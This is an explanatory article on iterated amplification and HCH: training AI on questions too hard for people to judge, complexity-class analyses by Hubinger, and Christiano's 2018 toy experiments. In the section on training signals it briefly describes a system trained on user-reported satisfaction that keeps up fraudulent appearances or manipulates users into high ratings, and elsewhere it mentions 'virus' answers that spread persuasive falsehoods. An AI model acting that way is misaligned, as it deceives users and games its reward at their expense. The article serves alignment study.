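# Iterated amplification, HCH and the assumption that answers are easier to check than to produce

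## The problem of training AI on questions no person can judge

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for any person to answer or even grade. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, the person combines the answers, and the system learns from the combined result. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the idea in a series of online posts in 2016. In January he described HCH, an imaginary human who can consult copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies. In October, *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) posed the general problem of using a question-answering system many times over to build a better one. Christiano had earlier called this "bootstrapping". After moving to the AI company OpenAI, he and two co-authors turned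 the idea into a training procedure and ran the first experiments with it, on small artificial problems, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018).

### Where a training signal comes from

A training signal measures how well a machine-learning system is doing at a task, in a form that a training program can use to improve the system. The label on a photograph and the score at the end of a game are both training signals. Machine-learning theory usually takes the signal as given and studies how to learn from it. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's post announcing the method, starts by observing that the signal has to come from somewhere.

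Christiano and colleagues sort tasks into three groups by where the training signal comes from. The signal is algorithmic if a program can compute it, as with the score in a game of Go. Nobody can write such a program for most useful tasks, but often a person can provide the signal instead. No simple rule settles whether a photograph shows a cat, for example, but anyone who looks at it can tell. This is a human signal. The remaining tasks are "beyond human scale". The usual example is designing a city's transit system, because no single person can produce a very good design or judge how good a finished one is. Setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network belong in the same group.

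A system can learn from a signal in two main ways. In supervised learning, engineers give the system inputs paired with correct outputs, and it learns to produce the matching output for a new input. When the outputs are things a person did, such as the movements of someone steering a robot arm, this is usually called imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts without being given the right answer, each attempt gets a score (the "reward"), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both ways of learning can use any of the three sources. Reinforcement learning on an algorithmic signal produces game-playing programs; on a human signal, it might produce a car that drives "well" by its passengers' standards. Learning from human scores was still fairly new in 2018, but companies now use it routinely to train chat assistants. For tasks beyond human scale,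 Christiano and colleagues saw no general method for either way of learning.

### Demonstrating an answer and judging one

A person can provide a training signal by demonstrating the task, for imitation learning, or by judging others' attempts at it, for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually fit a separate model to a sample of the person's judgments, then use it to score the many thousands of attempts the person has no time to look at.

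Demonstration fails for designing the transit system because nobody has a very good design to demonstrate. There is also no reason to expect a system that learns to copy people to end up much better than they are, and the goal on these tasks is to do better than people can.

Judging raises that ceiling somewhat, because people can often recognise good work they could not have done themselves, but it still depends on the judge recognising it. A serious transit proposal comes with demand forecasts, construction estimates and maintenance schedules, and an official who cannot absorb them all will approve the proposal that looks best on the parts she has read. Training an AI on her verdicts then rewards it for looking good on those parts. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano wants AI systems to improve on human abilities, which rules out mere imitation, and on human judgment, which rules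 out merely pleasing the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the same difficulty and proposes that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

In principle, the designers could train on data about the long-term health of real transit systems, but each new data point would take about ten years to arrive.

In practice, engineers pick something they can measure soon and that usually goes along with what they want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise it as a target. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system trained to raise the satisfaction that users report. Among ordinary services, reported satisfaction is a reasonable sign of real benefit, but a system that maximises it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.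 The problem arises because a strong optimiser searches well beyond the kinds of behaviour people had already seen, for which the link between ratings and benefit held. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already listed the wrong objective as one source of accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design.

One way to try to do without the judge is to write the goal down. Christiano objected in 2016 that a simple goal, such as minimising the chance that a bridge falls down, leaves out nearly everything else people care about, and that fully stating what they care about would be a massive project of its own. Another way is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what people do and infers what they want. For tasks beyond human scale, the program would have to predict what people would prefer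 if they could think far longer and more clearly than they can. The 2018 paper argues that this takes an extremely complex model of human thinking, which can't be tested against people's true preferences because nobody ever observes them.

### Splitting a question and checking an answer

Christiano's way round the problem depends on decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers help to answer it. In his 2016 example, a question-answering system cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but a person can work it out by asking the system subquestions. The person first asks how to measure solubility, and learns that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre. The answers are 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so the person concludes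 that sugar is about six times more soluble.

OpenAI applies the same approach to a task beyond human scale, defending a collection of servers and routers. A person can divide this into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Further division eventually produces tasks as small as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI acknowledges that this assumes a person can always see how to break a piece of the task into clear smaller pieces, and can do the smallest pieces unaided. If both assumptions hold, a training signal for small tasks can be used to build one for large tasks. Combining the pieces also takes work. For example, someone comparing two transit designs has to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth, and answers to subquestions about costs won't settle that.

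The other idea is verification, or checking, which means deciding whether an answer that someone else has produced meets the requirement. Producing the answer is called generation. Verification can be much easier than generation, as in sudoku. The puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid, divided into nine three-by-three boxes, with some digits already printed. The solver must fill in the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Solving a hard puzzle takes long chains of deduction, or guessing and backtracking. Checking a completed grid only requires looking at 27 groups of nine cells and confirming that the printed digits are unchanged. Someone who gave up on the puzzle can check a published solution in a few minutes without learning how to find one.

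Checking a solution to this puzzle is easier to split among people than finding one. Twenty-seven people could each check one group without speaking to each other. They could not solve the puzzle that way, because a digit in one box limits what can go in the rest of its row and column, so people filling separate boxes would contradict one another.

### P, NP, co-NP and PSPACE

Computer science has a precise version of the contrast between solving and checking, and much of the argument about amplification borrows its vocabulary. Problems are grouped into complexity classes, which *Complexity Theory* (Allender, Loui and Regan, 2012) describes as sets of problems solvable in the same amount of time (number of steps) or space (memory). The key measure is how fast that amount grows with the size of the input, *n*. Growth like *n*² or *n*³ is polynomial and by convention counts as manageable, while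 growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. For an input of size 100, *n*² is ten thousand steps, while 2ⁿ steps would take a machine that does a billion steps a second about forty trillion years.

Four classes matter here, all of them made up of questions with a yes-or-no answer.

**P** contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. One example is whether you can get from one station to another by train. A program can mark every station one stop from the start, then every station one stop from those, and so on, which quickly gives the answer even for a large network.

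**NP** is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a school can fit its exams into ten sessions so that no pupil has two at once. A clerk can check a proposed timetable pupil by pupil, but finding one that works may be harder. Everything in P is also in NP, because a computer that can answer a question in polynomial time needs no evidence.

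**co-NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no", rather than every "yes", has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is the problem of deciding whether it is true that *no* timetable fits the exams into ten sessions. A single working timetable shows that the answer is "no", but if the answer is "yes", the only evidence seems to be a very long list of timetables that failed. Swapping "yes" and "no" on each line of computation does not turn a machine for an NP problem into one for the corresponding co-NP problem. O'Connor (2023), in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, explains that the imaginary machine that defines NP outputs "yes" if even one of its possible lines of computation succeeds, so finding a line that fails does not settle the answer. Whether NP and co-NP are the same class is an open question.

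**PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win at five-in-a-row on a large squared board. Every move fills a square, so each game ends in a moderate number of moves. A program can therefore follow one line of play to the end and reuse the same memory for the next, though going through them all may take trillions of years. Evidence for a "yes" is also hard to check, because a winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, and written out in full it can be far too long for anyone to read. PSPACE includes P, NP and co-NP.

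Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some questions are harder to answer than their answers are to check. Nobody has proved this, or even that P differs from PSPACE, a class that contains NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* says the conjecture is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. William Gasarch has polled researchers on it three times, with between 100 and about 150 respondents each time. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) reports that the share who thought P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the experts in the last poll, it was 99%.

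These classes describe the worst case. *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes* explains that a problem requires *n*² steps if every algorithm for it takes that long on some input, and the inputs people care about may be easier. For example, computers solve ordinary sudokus in a fraction of a second, although the generalised puzzle, on grids of any size, is hard.

### Whether splitting needs easy checking

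Some questions are easy to split into parts even though their answers are almost as hard to check as to produce. To add a column of a thousand figures, a hundred people can each add ten and pass on the subtotals, but checking the grand total means reading all thousand figures and adding them again. Amplification may therefore not need answers that are easier to check than to find, as the solution to a sudoku is, although a person who combines a machine's answers would seem to need some way to tell whether they are good.

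In *Capability amplification*, Christiano granted that judging an argument may look easier than solving a problem from scratch, but he thought the difference was probably only superficial. He reasoned that a group of people with a reliable way to evaluate arguments would find it much easier to build good ones together. If so, most of the difficulty of solving a problem lies in judging the arguments.

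## HCH: a human who can consult copies of himself

In HCH, a group of copies of one person works on a question together. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published on 29 January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine to help him. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the definition.

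The definition unfolds into a tree, although it sounds circular. Suppose Hugh gets a hard question and asks the machine three smaller ones. It has to answer each as Hugh would, and Hugh would have a machine that he could ask further questions. Three more Hughs can therefore replace the machine, each with a machine of his own, and more Hughs can replace those machines. The Hughs who answer without asking anybody are the leaves of the tree. Each Hugh gets the same fixed time to think, say a day. Time spent waiting for replies doesn't count, because otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the top Hugh's day.

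Nobody could build HCH, because it requires perfect imitations of a person, as many as it takes to answer the question. It is a target for methods that people could build.

### Comparing two transit designs

Christiano and colleagues illustrate decomposition by comparing two designs for a public transit system, and their list of subquestions fits HCH without changes. The Hugh at the top asks how useful the designs are, what their total costs are and what risks each carries. The usefulness question splits into three more and the cost question into four, and those seven split into seventeen. The risks question stays whole. If nobody splits anything further, there are 28 Hughs, including the one at the top.

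Each Hugh sees very little of this. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, a worker sees only his question, the subquestions he has asked so far with their answers, and a space for his reply. Here is one branch of the transit tree, with invented figures for a tram line and a network of express buses:

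| Question Hugh sees | What he asks the copies below him | What he returns |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the two designs is better? | How useful is each? What does each cost in total? What could go wrong with each? | The express buses |
| What does each design cost in total? | What does each cost to build? To maintain? What other costs are there, such as disruption? How should costs now count against costs later? | The trams cost $300 million more over thirty years, with similar disruption |
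| What does each design cost to build? | What did comparable projects cost? How do these designs differ from them? | Trams $900 million, buses $500 million |
| What did comparable projects cost? | Nothing | Six projects, with their costs per kilometre |

The Hugh with the total-cost question never sees the six projects. One copy tells him that the trams cost $400 million more to build, another tells him that the buses cost $100 million more to maintain, and he subtracts. The Hugh at the top sees even less, only a sentence or two answering each of his three subquestions, and has to weigh those answers against each other.

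Some of the questions are about values. The copy weighing present costs against future ones asks about the interest on debt, what the money could earn elsewhere, and how much the timing of a cost matters in itself. Nobody can look up the answer to the last question, so in HCH the copies at every level of the tree answer it from Hugh's own preferences.

### How the recursion ends

Richard Kennaway, commenting under Christiano's post, asked how the process ever stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh does the same, and so does the next one. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, the chain of Hughs never ends and none of them does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that the process succeeds if Hugh answers what he can and splits only what is too complicated for him. Kennaway then stated more exactly that every question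 Hugh asks has to be smaller than the one he received, on some scale that cannot go down forever. For example, Hugh could write on each question how many more times anyone may split it.

If the questions don't shrink, the definition may not determine a single set of answers. Suppose Hugh responds to some question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply. A machine that answers "yes" satisfies the definition, since Hugh then says "yes" too, but so does a machine that answers "no". When the commenter cousin_it raised the problem, Christiano conceded that HCH "isn't uniquely defined" in such cases, even once the human has been specified. He added that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

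The mathematics is plainer in a forerunner of HCH, *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital, a website that hosted his early writing on AI. It uses J for a function that turns questions into answers, and Rᴶ for the answers Christiano would give after a few days with access to J. His considered judgment is a J for which J = Rᴶ, so that further reflection changes nothing. Mathematicians call such a J a fixed point, and a theorem of Brouwer's shows that at least one always exists if J may answer at random. The randomness is needed because Hugh might ask J the same yes-or-no question he was given and then say the opposite, in which case no definite answer from J would match his, but saying "yes" half the time would.

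The theorem doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is good. Christiano imagines an answer V, which he calls a virus, that leads anyone who reads it to give V as his own answer. If every copy returns V, the definition is satisfied. Loops can also cause errors without a virus. Someone who analyses chess by asking about each possible next position, and forgets that positions can repeat, may end up asking about a position in order to evaluate that same position. Any verdict is then consistent, although the right one is a draw. Christiano was optimistic that people could scrutinise their own reasoning closely enough to catch such failures. If they couldn't, he would want to concentrate on questions whose chains of subquestions eventually end.

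### Versions that someone could build

Christiano also defined three variants that replace perfect imitation with a real predictor, learner or market. HCHᴾ consists of a prediction algorithm P's predictions of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learner A looks for the output that gets the highest score from a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. In HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, participants in a market bet on what a human would say after consulting the same market.

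In each variant the human consults the imperfect system that actually exists, so HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions, but it is easier to implement. Engineers can record what a person says when she consults the current system and train P on the record, whereas nobody can observe what HCH would say. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier wording of the definition, compares max-HCHᴬ with a learner that maximises the score HCH itself would give. Christiano thought the second learner much more likely to act well, but nobody can give it feedback because nobody can observe HCH's scores.

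None of the variants can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano did not know whether they could be equally capable, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could and that HCHᴾ and HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ probably couldn't. He gave no reason, but a plausible one is that a predictor only copies Hugh's answers, whereas a learner that he scores can give better answers than he could, as long as he can recognise them as good. So max-HCHᴬ relies on verification in a way that HCH does not.

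Christiano was just as unsure whether the variants would keep reflecting the human's judgment. If the human refuses to rely on answers she can't follow, the system stays closer to her interests but is less capable.

### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, a copy receives a question and returns an answer, both as ordinary text, and then disappears. In strong HCH, which Christiano described in a separate post, Hugh can ask the same copy follow-up questions, and the messages can contain pointers. A pointer refers to something, such as a document or another copy, and the reader can open it or pass it on unopened.

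Pointers matter because each Hugh can read only a limited amount. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. The list is too long to give directly to the first worker, who has fifteen minutes in Ought's version, but pointers let him send each half to a different copy without reading either. The transit question needs something similar if the designs run to hundreds of pages.

When Hugh sends a copy a message, he gets a reply and a pointer to the updated copy, who remembers the exchange. He can ask a follow-up question of that copy or go back to the copy as he was before the exchange. Real people can't return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought would have a different worker read the notes and take over.

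### What a tree of Hughs could compute

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger (2020) asked how hard a question such a tree could answer. He replaced the human with H, an algorithm that can solve any problem in P but none outside it, and assumed that training produces a perfect model. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which the perfect model always answers correctly.

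Five-in-a-row shows why a tree of limited people can reach PSPACE. To find out whether the first player can force a win on a 15-by-15 board, H goes through the legal moves and asks a copy of himself the same question about each resulting position. H answers "yes" if at least one copy does when it is the first player's turn, or if every copy does when it is the opponent's. A copy who receives a finished game reads off the result. No copy asks more than 225 questions, and no branch is more than 225 moves long, but the whole tree covers every possible game. Christiano had described the same procedure for chess.

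Hubinger's proof covers every problem in PSPACE at once. It uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a long tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. The table tells the machine what to write, which way to move and what internal state to enter. For any problem in PSPACE, some Turing machine finds the answer on a tape of polynomial length. The strategy goes like this:

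1. The first H writes out the machine's starting position, meaning its state, the contents of the tape and the place of the head, and asks a copy what the machine will eventually answer.
2. Each copy works out one step from the position he receives. If the machine has not stopped, he writes out the new position and asks the next copy the same question.
3. The copy who sees the machine stop returns its answer, and every copy above him repeats it.

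Each copy does a polynomial amount of work because he handles only one step, on a tape of polynomial length. The chain of copies may be exponentially long, but its length doesn't add to any one copy's work. The last copy is right because he sees the machine stop, so the copy before him is also right, and so on back to the first.

*Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, July 2020) strengthens Hubinger's earlier result by extending it to EXP, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and mathematicians have proved that it is larger than P, so we can conclude that the ideal tree can do more than H alone without assuming P ≠ NP.

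A machine solving a problem in EXP may fill an exponentially long tape, which no copy could write into a question. H therefore asks about one cell at one moment, such as "What is in cell 5,000,000 at step 1,000,000,000,000?" The numbers are enormous but take few digits to write. A cell's contents depend on what was in that cell, where the head was and what state the machine was in one step earlier. The copy asks for those facts, the copies below him ask about the step before that, and the questions end at step zero, when the tape holds only the original problem. To get the final answer, the first H asks for the machine's state at a step so late that it must already have stopped.

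Strong HCH goes further because its copies can use pointers. A copy can hold a reference to the rest of a Turing machine's tape and look only at the part near the head, so the tape can be any length. Hubinger concludes that strong HCH accesses R, the class of yes-or-no questions that some program will always answer correctly given enough time. Ought had already made much the same observation, with each worker carrying out one step of a universal computer. These are all lower bounds. On Hubinger's corrected list, imitating H gives P and debate gives PSPACE.

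Commenters under Hubinger's first post doubted that we can learn much about real systems from the proofs. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, but a person has limited time. One commenter observed that he could solve small examples of an NP-complete problem but could not multiply a trillion numbers, although that task is in P. Another argued that no physical machine could behave like the perfect model on large problems outside P, so an argument that the perfect model is safe may not apply to the one engineers actually train. Hubinger broadly agreed, and described the proofs as something like analogies for how powerful the proposals are in theory.

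The doubt seems right, and the transit example suggests another. In these proofs H only looks up a rule and copies out the result, but a real Hugh has to decide what to ask and how much a shorter wait is worth. The proofs assume nothing about whether he is good at that.

### Why Hugh trusts the answers

None of these strategies requires anyone to verify an answer. The copy who sees the machine stop passes the result up, and the other copies repeat it. Hubinger says explicitly that H may be unable to check that the result is correct. He also considers a version in which H scores the model's answers. Even then, H first works out his own answer with the model's help, then scores the model's answer by how close it is to his.

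HCH's definition has no checking step either. Hugh accepts a figure for construction costs because it came from a copy who shares his aims and abilities and was trying to help, whereas someone who checks a finished sudoku doesn't need to know who solved it. The copies are as honest and careful as Hugh is, but if he tends to underestimate construction costs, they do too, and asking ten more of them won't reveal the error.

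Christiano suggests that Hugh could check for errors by redoing a comparison in a different way, or by asking whether his next step might introduce an error. But another copy answers that question, and Hugh trusts the reply on the same grounds as before. The checks help only if they remove more errors than they add, which depends on how reliable Hugh is to begin with.

Checking matters more if Hugh decides to search. To find the best plan for getting to the moon, he could divide all possible plans into two groups, even just by whether they start with "a", ask for the best plan in each, and compare the two winners. Finding the best plan then only requires reliably telling which of two plans is better. Christiano warns that such a search may turn up something very persuasive that is false. Hugh is less exposed to this if he builds up his answer from steps he understands. So HCH depends on the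 verification assumption only if Hugh chooses a strategy that does.

### Enlightened judgment and thinking for a long time

Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had plenty of problems. People often explain HCH as what Hugh would conclude if he could think for a very long time.

cousin_it asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies of Hugh, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that, with pointers, the tree could work out general relativity starting without calculus, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

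Nobody in the tree ever becomes an expert. A man who thinks for three million years can spend the first year learning calculus and use it from then on, but each Hugh in HCH has only one day. He can write down what he has worked out and ask a copy to continue, but that copy starts as a beginner and has to spend part of his own day reading the notes. On the other hand, HCH can give each of a billion options a fresh day's attention, and its Hughs don't get tired or bored. Their values don't change either, whereas a man who had thought alone for three million years might end up with quite different values, and it is unclear why his conclusions should count as Hugh's enlightened judgment. HCH is therefore different from one man thinking for a very long time, and it is much better defined. For HCH to be a useful target for training, a large team of Hughs, none of them an expert, only has to be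 able to do together what an expert can.

However many Hughs there are, they can't work out facts that require measurements, such as exactly how much Mars weighs. Christiano raises a more worrying objection himself. A four-year-old with the same machine would have nothing sensible to say about political economy and would still play terrible chess. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that adults are different in kind, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and have days to use the reply. If they aren't, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will get the wrong answers too, although their considered judgment might still be much wiser than they are. Adults do seem different at chess, since they can follow the rule of trying every move. Transit design has no such rule, so whether the difference holds there depends on how well real people can split questions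 they don't yet understand.

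## Iterated amplification: learning from a team of copies

HCH has a perfect imitation of a person at every point in the tree. Iterated amplification instead starts with a model that answers at random, and trains it on answers that a person has worked out with its help. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X. In a step called distillation, X learns to give immediately the answers that Amplify^H(X) takes many steps to reach.

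### The training loop

To answer a question Q, H first thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and a copy of X gives an answer A₁. H reads it, asks Q₂, and carries on until X has answered k subquestions, a number the designers fix in advance. H then gives an answer A to the original question. The training program stores the whole exchange as a transcript:

(Q, Q₁, A₁, ..., Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

X needs far more answers to learn from than a person could help produce. A second model, H′, therefore learns from transcripts to predict which subquestion H asks next and what H finally answers after reading the subanswers. H′ should need much less data than X, because it only has to split questions and combine answers.

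Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the program stores the transcripts.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help, which produces pairs (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning, so that it gives A when it receives Q.

H has to keep contributing transcripts throughout training. Early on, X's answers are mostly nonsense and H can make little use of them. Later the answers are good and H relies on them, so an H′ that had seen only the early transcripts would predict H badly.

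At first, H can only give good answers to questions that H can answer without help, and X learns to answer those. H can then use X's answers to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. Amplify^H(X) remains slightly better than X, so the target that X imitates improves as X does. If all goes well, the final model approximates what Christiano and colleagues call "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

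Such a team is never actually assembled. Each training answer involves a single split, because the copies of X answer their subquestions directly and don't split them again. The depth builds up over the course of training, as X's answers come to reflect earlier splits. The finished model doesn't contain the tree either, and may answer a question in a completely different way, using shortcuts that take in the whole problem. Christiano and colleagues consider this important, because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. The drawback is that the finished X doesn't show its user any steps, whereas in HCH, Hugh could protect himself from persuasive falsehoods by building his answer from steps he understood.

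### Working out σ⁵(x)

One of the tasks in the 2018 experiments is small enough to do by hand. A permutation σ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, and never sends two items to the same place. Here is one on eight numbers:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

σ⁵(1) is the number you reach by starting at 1 and applying σ five times. Following the table gives 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 3, so the answer is 3. H gets there faster with two rules, one for even powers and one for odd:

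σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 5 is 2 × 2 + 1, H uses the second rule with k = 2:

1. H asks X for σ²(1), and X answers 7.
2. H asks X for σ²(7), and X answers 8.
3. H looks up σ(8) in the table and finds 3.
4. H answers 3.

The third step is a "primitive question", which the program answers correctly from the table without involving X. H can learn about the table only through primitive questions.

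X could answer the first two because it had already learned to square. σ²(1) is σ(σ(1)), which H can find with two lookups and no help. X therefore learns squares and cubes first, then the powers from 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. To find σ⁶³(x), H asks X for a 31st power twice and looks up one value. A full HCH-style tree would need 31 copies of H for the same question.

H doesn't notice when X makes a mistake. If X wrongly gives 2 for σ²(1), H asks for σ²(2), gets 3, looks up σ(3), and answers 6, and X then trains on that wrong answer. Amplify^H′(X) is therefore slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X is one level down, and X is less accurate than the system it imitates. If X gets 99% of 31st powers right, and its errors are independent, only about 98% of the answers it trains on for the 63rd power will be right. X's answers for squares and cubes quickly become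 almost perfect, since the answers it trains on for these don't depend on X, and the higher powers can build on them.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) compared his proposal with AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go in much the same way. AlphaGo Zero learns to guess which move it will eventually choose and which player will win. To choose a move, it uses these guesses to guide 1,600 steps of search through possible continuations. It then trains its move guesses to match the result of the search. Better guesses make the next search stronger, which gives the guesses a better target. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the program played 4.9 million games against itself and distilled after every 25,000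 games, which makes about 196 rounds.

Expert iteration is the general name for this kind of training, in which a slow search acts as the expert and a fast model learns from it. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to the board game Hex. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

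All of these programs have an external objective, which amplification lacks. The rules of Go determine who has won. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that someone wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, so the program gets information about good play from the first game. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is the way H splits questions and combines the results. X therefore picks up H's biases, just as every copy in HCH shares Hugh's, and no final score corrects them. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general, and said that this was part of his motivation for running experiments. The game programs show how much such a loop can improve with an external objective, but they can't show that it would improve without one.

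### Five artificial tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five problems with known answers. In each, X receives a set of facts, called the context, and answers questions about it. H is a hand-written program that splits the questions.

| Task | What X has to find | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of σ | Into two questions about half the power | 7,000 |
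| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined from earlier variables | Into the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* | Into the sums with the first \* set to 0 and to 1 | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label on the group that a point belongs to | Into finding a point nearer the label, and then that point's label | 20,000 |
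| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Into finding the first stop, and then the distance from there | 24,000 |

The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 as X improved. H never saw a whole context, which matters for real uses, where a person might need to ask about the risks in a hundred-page design document. X read each context once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. H′ also consulted an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one, because early runs suggested this made training more stable.

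For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the correct answers. With amplification, the model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly, and used about twice as much computation per question. Producing a training answer meant running H′ and X between three and ten times each, and X trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as training on them.

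The larger difference was in the expert's workload. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. X still trained on a huge number of answers, but H′ and X produced them together. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, though they think learning how to split a task will generally still be easier than learning the whole task from examples.

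The researchers acknowledge that because H was a program, the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". All five tasks had answers that a computer could work out. This made success easy to measure, but the intended uses lack such answers. X learned by imitation, although the researchers suspected that many important applications would train it on scores. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask would come up often enough for X to learn it. To do the same for a transit system, the designers would have to foresee that comparing two tram lines leads to questions about interest rates.

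The experiments therefore show only that, when the splits are correct, the loop can be stable and efficient without an external objective. Work on AlphaGo Zero had not settled this.

### Checks in the shortest-path task

H has no way to catch a wrong subanswer in permutation powering, but it does in the shortest-path task. H can ask two primitive questions about the network: whether there is a link from one point to another, and what a random neighbour of a point is. To find the distance from x to y, H does the following:

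1. If there is a link from x to y, answer 1.
2. Otherwise, ask X for the first stop z on the way from x to y.
3. Check that there is a link from x to z. If there isn't, answer "?".
4. Ask X for the distance from z to y, add 1, and give that as the answer.

Suppose a network has a short route from A to D, A → B → D, and a longer one, A → C → E → D. If X names E as the first stop, the check fails because no link runs from A to E. H returns "?", so X isn't trained on a wrong number. If X names C, the check passes because the link exists, even though the route isn't the shortest, and H returns a distance of 3 instead of 2.

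H avoids some of the slow routes by comparing two candidates for the first stop. It asks X for one, then gets the other by asking X again or picking a random neighbour. It rejects any candidate that x has no link to. If both pass, it asks X how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. (The published procedure measures from z here, which looks like a mistake for y.) With B and C as candidates, X should give distances of 1 and 2, so H keeps B.

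In this procedure, H asks X the same question that H received, which breaks the rule that subquestions have to get smaller. X could therefore keep repeating the same bad first stop. The random neighbours provide new candidates, and H compares them and keeps the better ones, provided X's distances are good enough. This small search works because H can check a link for certain and can compare two candidates more easily than it can name the best one.

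Christiano and colleagues built some verification into one of their decompositions, and the procedure for union find uses similar ideas. In all five tasks, the answer "?" was available when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. The researchers excluded those cases when measuring X's progress, because a model can easily learn to predict "?" without learning the task. The permutation powering task gives better evidence that amplification can work without any checking.

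### Why a team should beat one copy

The loop improves X only if Amplify^H(X) gives better answers than X does alone. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is therefore that a human can coordinate several copies of X to perform better than a single copy. They point to human organisations, which often do much better than individuals, and argue that copies of X should be easier to organise than people.

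One reason is that the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from them. This seems right for a single round, but X never imitates the team perfectly, so it loses some of the gain each round. The gain has to stay larger than the loss as the questions get harder.

Another reason is that the copies don't have to work at the same time. Many tasks are hard to divide among people because each stage depends on the one before, but a copy of X can start when the previous copy has finished.

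The last reason is that the copies have no careers to protect or conflicting preferences to reconcile, since each is trained only to solve the problem it receives. This reason depends on training working as intended, and X might learn something slightly different from what its designers train it to do. A commenter under Christiano's 2017 post thought that making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach.

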